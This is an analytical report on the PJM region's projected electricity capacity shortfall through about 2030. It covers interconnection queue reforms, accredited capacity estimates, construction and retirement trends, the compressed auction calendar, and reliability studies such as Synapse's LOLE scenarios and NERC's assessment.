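The backlog of old requests shrank from 171 GW in December 2023 to 63 GW in July 2025 (Bielak 2025, *PJM Interconnection Queue Progress*). It fell to about 46 GW when PJM completed its studies for Transition Cycle 1, according to T&D World's *PJM Completes Transition Cycle 1 Interconnection Studies*. By mid-2026, about 30 GW remained.

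PJM (2026) announced on April 29 that developers had submitted 811 new projects totaling 220 GW, which greatly enlarged the queue in a single month. Much of that increase came from requests that built up during the pause, so it doesn't mean that PJM has become slower at processing them.

The earlier decline is also less impressive than it looks, because Bielak's totals left out about 61 GW of requests that PJM would study only after the transition. Khan's breakdown from October 2024 included them. In 2026, PJM required developers with such requests to reapply for Cycle 1 or lose their place, so some of the 220 GW counted as new has been waiting for years.

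The plants in Transition Cycle 2 come largely from PJM's earlier queues, and most of them won't have agreements until 2027. PJM said in August 2026 that no backlog from those queues remained, which is true in the sense that every active request is now in a study group.

After checking the applications, PJM accepted 715 of the 811 projects. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) and Modo Energy's *PJM's interconnection queue* give the latest totals:

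| Stage | Projects | Installed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1, accepted for study | 715 | 201.5 GW |
| Transition Cycle 2, in Phase 3 | Up to 278 | About 30 GW |
| Agreement signed, not yet operating | – | 51 GW |

Only about 232 GW of this is still waiting for approval. That figure excludes the 51 GW of plants that already have permission to connect.

### From proposed megawatts to accredited megawatts

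The queue's fuel mix has changed even more than its size. When PJM completed the studies for Transition Cycle 1, solar made up 56% of the output and natural gas 3%. In Cycle 1, gas makes up almost half and solar about 6%.

As a result, the average megawatt in the queue would now add much more to PJM's capacity supply. The monitor calculated that the 14,897 MW still active in Transition Cycle 1 at the end of 2025 would provide only 1,901 MW of accredited capacity, using PJM's ratings for 2027/2028. The 30,542 MW in Transition Cycle 2 would provide 10,233 MW, more than half of it from gas. The monitor describes these amounts as "expected to go into service", but its calculation assumes that developers build every plant.

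Only 15.6% of the megawatts that entered PJM's old queue had gone into service by the end of 2025. The longer a project stays in the queue, the more likely it is to be completed. For projects still in the old queue, the monitor used historical completion rates to estimate how much capacity developers would build, then applied the accreditation ratings. The first column shows the capacity rights that developers requested, which limit how much a plant can sell as capacity.

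| Type | Capacity rights requested | Likely to be built | Accredited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and coal | 5,141 MW | 3,586 MW (69.8%) | 2,551 MW |
| Batteries | 2,098 MW | 144 MW (6.9%) | 84 MW |
| Renewables | 17,089 MW | 9,061 MW (53.0%) | 903 MW |
| All projects | 24,372 MW | 12,813 MW (52.6%) | 3,559 MW |

A similar calculation gives a rough value for Cycle 1. These projects are at the beginning of the process, so the 15.6% rate for everything that entered the old queue is a better match than the rates in the table. For the 99.8 GW of gas plants, with the 75% rating of a combined cycle plant:

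99.8 GW × 0.156 × 0.75 = about 11.7 GW of accredited capacity

The table below does the same for the other main types, using PJM's ratings for 2029/2030 and assuming all storage is four-hour batteries. It leaves out 8.7 GW of hybrid, hydroelectric and other projects.

| Type | Installed capacity proposed | Accredited capacity if all built | Accredited capacity at 15.6% completion |
|---|---|---|---|
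| Natural gas | 99.8 GW | 74.9 GW | 11.7 GW |
| Storage | 60.0 GW | 34.2 GW | 5.3 GW |
| Nuclear | 17.3 GW | 16.6 GW | 2.6 GW |
| Solar | 11.8 GW | 0.8 GW | 0.1 GW |
| Wind | 3.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 0.2 GW |
| Total | 192.8 GW | 127.9 GW | About 20 GW |

So a queue of about 200 GW might eventually yield 20 GW of accredited capacity, roughly three times PJM's shortfall for 2028/2029. This estimate depends heavily on the completion rate, which should rise because PJM's entry requirements are stricter and capacity prices are far higher than when most of the old projects dropped out. But some of the gas plants will be simple turbines with lower ratings, and the nuclear projects include small reactors that are new to PJM's region. If developers built only 6.9% of the storage, the total would fall to about 17 GW.

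### Faster routes

PJM has created several ways around the main process. The largest so far is the Reliability Resource Initiative, which let developers add projects to Transition Cycle 2 during two weeks in early 2025. According to FERC, developers submitted 89 eligible projects with 21.4 GW of installed capacity, and PJM selected 51 with 11.8 GW. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn almost a third of the selected capacity, leaving 7.95 GW.

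These projects and the rest of their group are due to receive agreements in early 2027. A new plant that took three years to build after that would open in 2030. Upgrades to existing plants, which made up about half of all the applications PJM received, could be ready sooner.

PJM chose the projects by scoring them, and the Environmental Law & Policy Center, an advocacy group, objected that the scores favored gas plants. Gas was only 6% of the capacity in PJM's queue at the time, according to PV Tech's *PJM fast-tracking interconnection plan could favour gas-fired plants over renewables*. Gas plants have much higher accreditation ratings than wind or solar, so a program meant to add capacity quickly would tend to favor them.

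Developers selected for PJM's fast-track interconnection review may still be unable to get equipment. Advanced Power Services asked to change its plans for a $2 billion gas plant after PJM had selected it, because of a backlog in gas turbine orders. PJM objected that an exception would be unfair to other developers (Howland (2026), in *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*). FERC denied the request because granting it could harm those developers (Howland (2026), in *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM's fast-track review*).

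The Expedited Interconnection Track opened on July 31, 2026, and runs through the end of 2027. PJM will consider up to 10 projects per calendar year and expects each to have an agreement about 10 months after its developer submits a complete application. PJM studies these projects one at a time, as it did in the old queue, but argues that strict entry requirements make withdrawals less likely.

Each project in PJM's expedited interconnection track must provide at least 250 MW of accredited capacity. At PJM's ratings for 2029/2030, that takes about 333 MW of combined cycle gas, 439 MW of four-hour batteries or 3,570 MW of solar panels. The state must also agree to support faster approval of the site. Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026) lists a $500,000 study deposit, a further deposit of $15,000 per MW, full control of the site and operation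 within three years. The deposits would total $9.5 million for the 600 MW gas plant.

If developers filled all 20 places, the track would add at least 5,000 MW of accredited capacity, almost three-quarters of the 2028/2029 shortfall. Shapiro told FERC that 10 projects a year were too few, but PJM had received only three applications by August 18. A developer who applied that month could meet the three-year limit by opening a plant in the summer of 2029, after the 2028/2029 delivery year ends.

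Developers can also use existing connections. PJM (2026) lists two FERC-approved options. A new plant can take over the capacity rights of a retiring one, and an owner can add generation at a site that does not use its whole connection. Both options could avoid some of the grid upgrades that a new site would need, but the capacity they add depends on which owners decide to retire plants or share their connections.

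The monitor opposes letting owners transfer these rights. It argues that the rights should end when a plant closes, because the owner could otherwise block competitors or charge them high prices for grid access. PJM (2025) called the claim about market power inaccurate, and FERC approved the transfers in 2026.

### The November 2026 proposal

On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve a new process called Fast Energization. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), PJM would study new power plants and large customers together and reduce the expected time from two years to one. The process would begin with quick rounds of analysis to give developers an early idea of their costs. Developers would then have to meet stricter financial and readiness requirements sooner than they do now.

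A joint study could find cheaper combinations, such as a power plant close enough to a data center that both need fewer new lines. It would also show states which upgrades a data center requires, so that states could charge the data center for them. PJM would also offer new types of transmission service, including temporary service for customers that can limit their grid use while upgrades are being built. In June, FERC (2026) had raised concerns about how grid operators connect large loads, which it suggested defining as new customers with a peak of at least 50 MW at one site.

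Combining the studies could also create new delays. Data centers change their plans too, and a canceled project could alter the results for power plants in the same group. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned PJM's board in October that the combined process could mean longer waits for data centers and power plants, according to *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (Isabel Miller, 2026), which relied on news coverage. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association also expects the combined process to slow new connections (*The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, 2026).

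PJM's record gives some reason for doubt. Its studies for Transition Cycle 2 will take nearly 20 months if they finish on schedule, even though that cycle started with fewer projects than Cycle 1. In June 2026, the industry group Advanced Energy United saw significant progress in grid operators' reforms but no evidence yet that the operators were processing requests faster (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*).

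PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Even if PJM began accepting applications immediately and met the one-year target, the first agreements would come in spring 2028. The proposal could matter a good deal in the 2030s, but it comes too late to bring many new plants online by May 2029.

### Did PJM's process cause the delay?

In October 2022, before FERC approved the timetable, an organization representing regulators from all 13 states in PJM's region said that waiting until 2026 to process new requests, and then taking two years to study them, was "too long", according to pv magazine's *All 13 states in PJM grid region* (2022). The states still supported the plan as an improvement over the existing process, but wanted its deadlines to be an upper limit.

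The pause mattered much more after the capacity price jumped in July 2024. PJM generally wouldn't start studying a plant proposed in response to the new price until September 2026, unless the plant won a place in the Reliability Resource Initiative. That program turned away 9.6 GW of eligible projects in 2025. Not all of those plants would have been built, but their applications are good evidence that developers wanted to respond to the higher price and that PJM's process held some of them back.

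PJM replies that approval is no longer the main obstacle. It has processed more than 300 GW of projects since 2020, and developers have signed agreements for over 100 GW. PJM says that many of the projects in the 51 GW not yet operating are held up by state permits and supply chains, or that their developers aren't building them. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026), by the president of the power producers' trade group, makes a similar point. It counts more than 55 GW of approved projects and argues that developers need new transmission lines and contracts with data centers.

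The 51 GW supports PJM's defense less well once it is converted into accredited capacity. The monitor expects 3,559 MW from the old queue, and Transition Cycle 1 would add at most 1,901 MW. These two groups probably include most of the 51 GW, but together they would provide about 5,460 MW, less than the 6,831 MW shortfall for 2028/2029.

PJM's process is therefore partly responsible for the shortage, mainly because it kept out new gas plants and batteries after prices rose. Faster studies can't recover that time. Most of the new plants that could still open by May 2029 already have agreements or are in Transition Cycle 2, and their remaining delay depends increasingly on construction.

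## Construction records: how fast approved plants are built

In May 2026, power plants with a combined size of about 50 GW had an interconnection agreement in PJM's region but were not fully operating. Developers were building less than a third of that. Embert (2026), in *Construction Metrics*, divided the total by stage:

| Stage | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and procurement | 26,169 MW | 53% |
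| Under construction | 12,669 MW | 25% |
| Under construction and partly operating | 3,220 MW | 6% |
| Suspended | 7,647 MW | 15% |

During engineering and procurement, a developer is still designing the plant and buying equipment. A suspended project keeps its agreement while the developer pauses work. Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, warns that a project can reach the last milestone before construction and still never begin.

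Other published totals are somewhat higher. For example, PJM reported a total of about 54 GW for 2025, including agreements it had offered but developers had not yet signed.

### What the approved plants would add

Most of the approved plants are solar farms. The figures below, from PJM's *2025 Regional Transmission Expansion Plan* (2026), show the capacity rights of approved projects as of the end of 2025. The last column multiplies those rights by PJM's ratings for 2028/2029, with every gas project counted as a combined cycle plant and all storage as four-hour batteries.

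| Type | Projects | Capacity rights | Suspended part | Accredited capacity if all built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 12 | 4,510 MW | 1,235 MW | 3,520 MW |
| Storage | 48 | 2,673 MW | 414 MW | 1,580 MW |
| Solar | 321 | 14,710 MW | 3,055 MW | 1,470 MW |
| Wind | 28 | 1,802 MW | 499 MW | 610 MW |
| Hybrid, hydroelectric and oil | 31 | 1,671 MW | 115 MW | – |
| Total | 440 | 25,365 MW | 5,318 MW | About 7,200 MW |

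If developers finished every project, these plants would provide slightly more accredited capacity than the 6,831 MW PJM lacks for 2028/2029. The table leaves out Transition Cycle 1, which PJM still listed as under study at the time. However, some owners have already sold capacity from unfinished plants in the auctions, so completing those plants would not reduce the published shortfall.

Twelve gas projects account for about half of the accredited total. All of the suspended gas capacity is in one project, which would provide about 960 MW of accredited capacity, the same amount as 9,600 MW of solar panels.

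Few of the approved plants burn gas. PJM's *Interconnection Queue Update* (2026) lists 498 projects with agreements on March 31, including 353 solar farms and 16 gas plants. Virginia, which has the most data centers, also had the most approved generation, at 11.3 GW, but only two of its 99 projects were gas plants.

Solar and wind farms could still lower energy prices. Aurora Energy Research, a consulting firm, estimated that adding 5 GW of each by 2028 would save PJM's customers $10.9 billion over ten years. The clean energy research group RMI commissioned the estimate, which St. John reports in *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*.

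### How many approved plants get built

Since 1999, projects with 143,034 MW of capacity rights have reached agreements with PJM. By the end of 2025, 78,310 MW of that was in service and developers had withdrawn 38,378 MW, according to PJM. Developers built about two-thirds of the approved capacity that is no longer pending.

That rate may be too optimistic for today's projects, because gas plants make up three-quarters of the completed capacity. Nationally, 41% of projects that signed agreements between 2000 and 2022 later withdrew, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data that St. John cites. In PJM, Bielak counted 29 GW of withdrawals among projects that had signed since 2015.

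Withdrawals have continued despite high capacity prices. Between January and May 2026, developers withdrew 9,768 MW, including 990 MW that had reached the construction phase. Many of the remaining projects are running late. In the last quarter that Embert reviewed, about 35% of projects changed their expected date for sending their first test power to the grid.

### Why construction runs late

When a developer can't meet a deadline in its agreement, it asks PJM to change the deadline. Developers made more than 100 such requests in 2025. Embert recorded permitting delays as the cause 40 times and equipment delays 30 times. In another 13 cases, the local transmission company had postponed the date when it could supply the grid power a new plant needs for testing. Permitting was again a more common cause than equipment in early 2026, with nine requests to three.

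These counts give a small solar farm the same weight as a large gas plant. Since most approved projects are solar, the counts probably understate how much accredited capacity is waiting for equipment, especially gas turbines.

State and local governments issue permits. Rural opposition to solar and wind farms is growing, and St. John reports that Ohio is making it harder for clean energy projects to get permits. Ohio has 10.1 GW of approved projects, second only to Virginia, and 69 of its 88 projects are solar farms. Illinois and Virginia are trying to make permitting easier, but progress has been slow.

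PJM's own queue caused some of the permitting delay after approval, although PJM is right that it can't make an approved developer build. Abraham Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, interviewed developers for a 2024 report. Many had stopped working on permits and equipment orders because they didn't know when PJM would finish its studies. By the time they had an agreement, inflation had changed the economics of their projects.

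Grid upgrades can also take years. David Mindham of EDP Renewables, a large wind and solar developer, told St. John that utilities want several years to build even simple upgrades. Halcyon, which analyzes utility data, found that upgrades for new power plants were far more likely to miss their completion dates than other grid projects in PJM's region. Silverman says this is because utilities earn a regulated profit on their own investments but not on upgrades that developers pay for, so they use scarce equipment for their own projects first.

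Many developers also need a long-term buyer before they can borrow, because PJM's auction guarantees a price for only one year. PA Environment Daily's *PJM Report Offers 'Frank' Assessment Of Wholesale Electricity Market* (2026) describes a PJM paper from May that discussed both reluctant investors and long construction times. Thomas, who represents power producers, has argued that contracts with data center owners could solve the financing problem.

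Solar and wind projects that began construction after July 4, 2026, must be operating by the end of 2027 to receive the main federal tax credits. Developers who started earlier have more time. The deadline may lead some developers to cancel projects, but solar's low capacity rating limits the effect on PJM's shortage.

### Build times for power plants and data centers

Gas plants now take five to seven years to complete because of turbine backlogs and competition for construction firms, according to St. John. Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council says developers can build storage about two years faster.

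In October 2026, PJM accepted the first projects in its Expedited Interconnection Track: two Engie battery projects totaling nearly 1.7 GW and a 455 MW upgrade to an LS Power gas plant. PJM expects all three to be online by mid-2029 (Howland, 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*).

| Project | Approximate time to operation |
|---|---|
| New gas plant | 5–7 years |
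| New battery | 3–5 years |
| Engie's batteries and LS Power's gas upgrade | 3 years, including PJM's approval |
| Large data center | 1–2 years |

The battery range is the gas range minus Rutigliano's two years, and the data center range is the estimate by Xie and colleagues. A data center and a gas plant started on the same day could therefore open three to six years apart.

Upgrades avoid some of the work a new site requires, and developers complete them somewhat more often. Of the upgrades proposed to PJM since 1999, 23.2% reached operation, compared with 17.1% of all projects. Enverus' *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* predicts that upgrades and smaller generating units, such as engines and fuel cells, will benefit most from faster approval until the supply of large turbines improves.

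Data centers also run late. SynMax, which sells data on construction progress, expected 5.6 GW of data center demand to come online by August 2026, 3 GW of it in Virginia. It then judged that 2.2 GW of this would probably or very probably miss the summer. It estimated that a 384 MW campus in Conesville, Ohio, would open in late August at the earliest, two months behind schedule. Such delays would give PJM little relief, because a new gas plant takes several years longer to build than a data center.

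### Capacity added since 2022

The PJM region added almost no gas capacity in 2024 and 2025. The table shows Embert's figures for generation placed in service, along with an estimate of that generation's accredited capacity at PJM's 2028/2029 ratings. The totals include small amounts of coal and nuclear capacity.

| Year | Gas | Solar | Wind | Storage | Total | Accredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
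| 2022 | 1,983 MW | 1,074 MW | 0 MW | – | 3,056 MW | 1,650 MW |
| 2023 | 3,279 MW | 1,301 MW | 282 MW | 61 MW | 4,977 MW | 2,870 MW |
| 2024 | 5 MW | 4,451 MW | 286 MW | 43 MW | 4,785 MW | 570 MW |
| 2025 | – | 2,713 MW | 255 MW | 20 MW | 3,017 MW | 390 MW |
| 2026, to May | 940 MW | 847 MW | 13 MW | 16 MW | 1,815 MW | 830 MW |

Developers added almost as many megawatts in 2024 as in 2023, but the 2024 additions had about 80% less accredited capacity. The 940 MW of gas added in early 2026 contributed more to PJM's capacity supply than all the solar farms added in the previous two years.

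### Capacity retired

In 2025, owners retired 1,000 MW of generation. The largest was Indian River 4, a 410 MW coal unit in the Delmarva Power and Light zone. At the rating for coal, it would have provided about 350 accredited MW, so closing it offset almost nine-tenths of what the year's new plants added.

PJM's auction records show the combined effect of plant openings, closures and other changes over a longer period. According to PJM, the figures are for installed generating capacity inside the region at the time of each auction and include some planned plants.

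| Delivery year | Installed capacity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020/2021 | 197,805 MW | – |
| 2021/2022 | 198,727 MW | +922 MW |
| 2022/2023 | 193,412 MW | −5,314 MW |
| 2023/2024 | 189,705 MW | −3,708 MW |
| 2024/2025 | 191,133 MW | +1,429 MW |
| 2025/2026 | 186,134 MW | −4,999 MW |

The total has since recovered to 193,379 MW for 2028/2029, but new plants contributed only 317.1 MW of accredited capacity to that year's auction, and upgrades added another 207.6 MW.

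More closures are likely. At the end of 2025, owners had asked to retire another 8,335 MW, including 2,620 MW of coal in the American Electric Power zone. More than a third of the region's installed capacity is over 40 years old, according to Monitoring Analytics.

### Plants that stay open or change fuel

Keeping an old plant running is the fastest way to avoid losing capacity because its grid connection and most of its equipment are already in place. Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* lists three reasons owners may not retire plants as planned: higher capacity prices, federal orders and changes in state policy.

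PJM can contract with an owner to pay for postponing a plant's retirement when the grid needs the plant for reliability. PJM has counted plants under these contracts in its auctions since 2026/2027, and offered them at a price of zero for 2028/2029. The 6,831 MW shortfall therefore remains even after counting these plants, and the region will lose their capacity when the contracts end unless something replaces it.

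The Department of Energy can also order a plant to stay available under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which covers emergencies. It issued five such orders to PJM in 2025:

- Three required Constellation Energy to keep units 3 and 4 at its Eddystone plant available.
- Two allowed Talen Energy's Wagner unit 4 to run for more hours than its environmental limits permit.

An order lasts only 90 days, although the department has extended the one for Eddystone several times. Charles River Associates expects the department to use this authority more widely. These orders can reduce the risk of blackouts in a particular season, but they are harder to use in planning for 2028 because nobody can be sure that the department will keep renewing them.

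The 2,620 MW of coal capacity in the American Electric Power zone would provide about 2,230 MW of accredited capacity at the 2028/2029 rating, almost a third of that year's shortfall. Keeping those units open would reduce the shortfall by that much only if the auction didn't already count them, for example as plants converting to gas.

Conversions from coal to gas supplied about 2,000 accredited MW in the July 2026 auction, but they mostly preserve existing capacity. Coal and gas plants together sold 2,698 MW more than in the previous auction, slightly less than the roughly 2,800 MW from higher ratings for existing gas plants. Some coal plants also retired, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*.

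### The compressed auction calendar

PJM normally holds its main auction more than three years before the delivery year to give developers time to respond. It has held its recent auctions much closer to the delivery year.

| Delivery year | Auction | Time before delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | July 2024 | 10 months |
| 2026/2027 | July 2025 | 10 months |
| 2027/2028 | December 2025 | 17 months |
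| 2028/2029 | July 2026 | 23 months |
| 2029/2030 | December 2026 | 29 months |
| 2030/2031 | Normal schedule | More than 36 months |

PJM's *Planning Parameter Deadline Reform* (2026) confirms that the 2030/2031 auction will return to the normal schedule, which means holding it by about May 2027. PJM warns that its new accreditation calculations make some deadlines before the auction "at best tight and at worst unworkable." Howland reported that the monitor and ratepayer advocates want PJM to postpone the December 2026 auction. A postponement would give developers less notice for 2029/2030 too.

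PJM's normal schedule of holding capacity auctions three years ahead would give battery developers and owners planning upgrades a realistic chance to respond to prices. But a new gas plant currently takes more than three years to build, so its developer would still have to start years before knowing the price.

The July 2026 auction gave 23 months' notice, too little time to build a new gas plant at any price, so its result is little evidence of whether high prices attract such plants. This weakens a criticism by Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research, who argued that the result proved the market attracts neither new power plants nor more demand response (Howland 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

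Hoos has a stronger case on demand response, in which customers agree to cut their use. These customers don't have to build a power plant, so they should be able to respond within 23 months. But the demand response offered in PJM's auctions fell from 9,321 installed MW for 2024/2025 to 7,714 MW for 2028/2029, even though the price rose from $28.92 to $325 per MW-day. The auction results don't show why offers fell, but long construction times can't be the main reason.

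### Two projects that start in July 2026

Suppose two developers already had interconnection agreements when PJM published the July 2026 auction results. On that day, one decided to build a gas plant and the other a battery.

| | Gas plant | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Build time | 5–7 years | 3–5 years |
| Opening | July 2031 to July 2033 | July 2029 to July 2031 |
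| First full delivery year | 2032/2033 to 2034/2035 | 2030/2031 to 2032/2033 |

Neither the battery nor the gas plant would open in time for the 2028/2029 delivery year, whose price prompted the decision. The battery could open a month after that year ends if everything goes well, and the gas plant would open at least two years after the battery.

Without an agreement, the battery's schedule depends on how quickly PJM approves it. Engie's projects should have agreements about ten months after their applications, which leaves roughly two years for construction before mid-2029. A battery in Cycle 1 would probably get its agreement around May 2028 and open in mid-2030 if construction also took two years.

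The gas developer could wait for a turbine while PJM studies the project, so approval might add little to the total time. But the developer would then have to pay for the turbine before knowing what its grid connection will cost. Hoos told St. John that projects without an agreement by early 2027 will struggle to open even by 2032.

Engie's batteries and LS Power's upgrade would together provide about 1,300 accredited MW at 2029/2030 ratings, if the batteries run for four hours and the upgrade is to a combined cycle plant. That is almost a fifth of the 2028/2029 shortfall, but the projects will arrive about a year after that delivery year begins.

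Batteries that PJM approved earlier have a better chance of opening by June 2028. The largest battery in Transition Cycle 1 is RWE's 500 MW Fourth Quarter project in Maryland, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. If RWE signed its agreement by the January 2026 deadline and needs two years to build the project, it could open in early 2028. With a four-hour duration, the project would provide about 295 MW of accredited capacity.

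A developer would have had to start a gas plant between June 2021 and June 2023 to open it by June 1, 2028. PJM's capacity auctions for 2022/2023, 2023/2024 and 2024/2025 cleared at $50.00, $34.13 and $28.92 per MW-day, so developers had little reason to expect the higher prices that followed. Much of the 2028 shortage therefore results from investment decisions that companies made before the capacity price rose.

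Battery developers could have started as late as June 2025, almost a year after the price jumped. Batteries and hybrid plants committed 14 accredited MW for 2025/2026 and 478 MW for 2028/2029. PJM officials told reporters the latest increase was an early signal of "more to come", according to New Project Media, but 478 MW equals only 7% of the shortfall.

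## Models of when supply could catch up

Most of the power plants that developers started after capacity prices rose will open after May 2029, so PJM will stay short of capacity for several years if data centers grow as forecast. How often the shortage would cause power cuts depends on the weather and on which plants break down. Planners estimate this with computer simulations, usually as the loss of load expectation (LOLE), the expected number of days a year on which supply falls short of demand. PJM plans for an LOLE of 0.1, or one day in ten years.

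The consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics led a September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania PUC, the state's utility regulator. The study estimated that if demand follows PJM's forecast, PJM's LOLE would reach 0.59 in 2030, nearly six times the standard.

### How a reliability model works

Suppose that a small grid has three 100 MW plants, each of which is out of service 10% of the time. Demand reaches 200 MW on ten days a year, and the example ignores all other days. The grid runs short on one of the ten days if at least two plants fail:

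(3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.028

The chance of a shortage on a single high-demand day is 0.028. With ten such days in a year, the loss of load expectation (LOLE) is 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 days a year. Adding a fourth identical plant lowers the LOLE to 0.037 days a year, because three plants would then have to fail on the same day to cause a shortage.

PJM (2025) uses its own software to simulate supply and demand hour by hour. A simulation of this kind works roughly as follows:

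1. Planners take the weather from a past year and estimate what hourly demand would be if that weather returned, given the forecast growth in load.
2. They estimate wind and solar output in the same weather. The software then picks other plants to fail at random, with more failures in severe cold.
3. The software compares supply with demand in every hour. If supply falls short in any hour, that day counts as one day of lost load.
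4. Planners repeat the simulation many times with different weather and different failures, and average the results.

LOLE doesn't measure how severe a shortage is. A brief shortage of 50 MW counts as much as one of 5,000 MW that lasts all evening. Liu and Mays (2026), in *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints*, use a PJM estimate of 0.323 hours of shortage a year. At the standard of one shortage day in ten years, that is about three hours per shortage day. During those hours, grid operators would normally cut off some customers in turn, and the rest of the region would keep its power.

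### The Synapse study

Synapse and its partners used two models. The first projected which plants companies would build and retire through 2040. The second tested how reliable the resulting fleet would be through 2030. They ran three scenarios:

| Scenario | Data center load | Supply | LOLE, 2027–2029 | LOLE, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | PJM's 2026 forecast | No new policies, gradual improvement through 2040 | Above 0.1 | 0.59 |
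| High Load and Low Supply | Higher than PJM's forecast | Constrained through 2040 | Above 0.1 | 13.20 |
| No New Data Centers | No additions after 2026 | – | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |

In The Express' *Study warns of electricity shortages unless supply keeps pace* (2026), Johns Hopkins researcher Silverman said of the Reference result that "we're running the grid at the red line."

In the High Load and Low Supply scenario, PJM would run short on more than 13 days in 2030. Synapse calls this a worst case and attributes it largely to a surge in data centers, whose electricity use grows by more than 200 million MWh between 2029 and 2030. If that increase happened within one year, it would average:

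200,000,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = about 22,800 MW

That is more than the 21,470 MW of data center load in PJM's auction forecast for 2028/2029, and nearly three times the load utilities measured in July 2025. Developers would have to connect it all in about a year. The scenario is useful as a stress test, but 13 days is an unlikely outcome.

Sierra Club's *Harrisburg Has Been Warned* (2026) says the worst case would also bring "power prices that customers cannot absorb." This is an environmental group's description, not a price forecast. A deeper shortage would raise energy prices, but the price collar limits its effect on capacity prices through May 2030.

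### The risk in 2027 and 2028

Synapse found that PJM would miss the standard in every year from 2027 through 2030 in both scenarios with new data centers. It attributes the 2030 result mainly to a surge in data center additions that year, so neither 0.59 nor 13.20 applies to 2027 or 2028.

It is possible to estimate the risk in those years from the auction shortfalls. Liu and Mays fitted a curve to a consulting firm's results for PJM:

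LOLE = 0.1 × e^(−35 × (z − 1))

Here, z is the region's capacity divided by its requirement. The LOLE is 0.1 at z = 1 and roughly doubles for every 2% that capacity falls below the requirement. The first three rows below use this curve to estimate LOLE from PJM's shortfalls, and the last uses it to estimate the shortfall from Synapse's LOLE.

| Case | Gap to the requirement | LOLE | Roughly one day every |
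|---|---|---|---|
| 2027/2028, with the January 2026 load forecast | 1.8% | 0.18 | 5 years |
| 2027/2028, as auctioned | 4.3% | 0.45 | 2 years |
| 2028/2029, as auctioned | 4.4% | 0.46 | 2 years |
| 2030, Synapse's Reference scenario | 5.1% | 0.59 | 20 months |

These are rough estimates. The curve covers capacity between 96% and 106% of the requirement, and three of the four cases fall slightly below that range. Synapse's worst case is too far outside it to include.

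The Reference result for 2030 is therefore only moderately worse than the shortage PJM already has for 2028/2029. If the estimates are right, power cuts from a lack of capacity would still be unlikely in any given year through 2028, but several times more likely than PJM's standard allows.

Synapse's reliability simulation ends in 2030, so the study doesn't estimate when PJM would meet the standard again. In the Reference scenario, supply gradually improves through 2040. In the worst case, local generators fall 2% to 19% short of the region's electricity needs from 2031 through 2040.

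### Why the load forecast matters most

PJM meets its standard only in the No New Data Centers scenario, which makes data center load the most important assumption. The worst case is weaker evidence of load's importance because it changes both load and supply.

When the Pennsylvania PUC (2025) requested proposals for the study, it asked for independent 15-year load forecasts, including specific forecasts for data centers, but the Reference scenario relies on PJM's forecast. O'Leary (2026) criticized the reaction to the study for this reason in *The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania*, an article published by the Ohio River Valley Institute. The article cites the analytics firm Enverus, which forecasts only about half as much growth in peak load as PJM does, with the largest difference over the next five years.

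A rough calculation suggests that if Enverus is right, most of the 2030 shortage in the Reference scenario would disappear without additional plants. PJM's peak was 156,256 MW in 2025, and its forecast for 2029/2030 is 171,916 MW. Half of that growth is about 7,800 MW, or 4.6% of the forecast peak. With a peak that much lower and the same supply, the curve gives an LOLE of about 0.12, close to the standard.

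One year of meter readings isn't enough to tell which forecast for 2030 is right, and the choice of forecast affects the result more than any detail of the reliability simulation.

O'Leary also notes that PJM's planning already includes a 20% reserve margin to protect against shortages. This argument is weaker because PJM needs that margin just to meet the one-in-ten standard, so it provides no additional protection against the shortages that Synapse projects.

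Supply assumptions matter too, because new capacity could also close the gap. Synapse Energy Economics' earlier study, *The Next Decade in PJM*, argues that solar, wind, storage and measures to reduce demand could come online faster than new gas plants, but that existing policies and rules hold them back. Much of that potential would have to come from storage and lower demand, because PJM gives solar little capacity credit.

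### The national assessment

The Long-Term Reliability Assessment from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability standards, projects that PJM's reserves will fall below the "reference margin level" in 2029. That level is the reserve above forecast peak demand that a region needs to ensure sufficient supply. Searfoorce (2026), of the Pennsylvania PUC, presented the projection in February.

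The outlook has worsened within a year. The Pennsylvania PUC's previous annual report projected that PJM would have adequate capacity through 2033 if developers finished planned projects on time, though it relayed a NERC warning that extreme weather could cause problems as soon as 2026. The PUC's *Electric Power Outlook for Pennsylvania 2025-2030* (2026) attributes the risks in NERC's newer assessment to a possible mismatch between plant retirements, load growth and the pace of new generation.

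ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional organizations that work with NERC, warns in *Resource Adequacy Concerns Loom Amid Surging Load Growth* (2026) that PJM could fall short as early as the end of the decade without timely new plants and action on possible retirements. One of its cases assumes that developers build only 30% of potential new resources. ReliabilityFirst's representative Diane Holder told Pennsylvania senators in April that the risk was higher and emerging sooner than before, according to PA Environment Daily's *Senate Committee Hears Electric Grid Issues Getting Worse* (2026). ReliabilityFirst's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2026) uses data collected for NERC's assessment, so its agreement with NERC is not independent confirmation.

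| Source | First year below the standard it uses |
|---|---|
| PJM's auctions | 2027/2028 |
| Synapse, Reference scenario | 2027 |
| NERC | 2029 |
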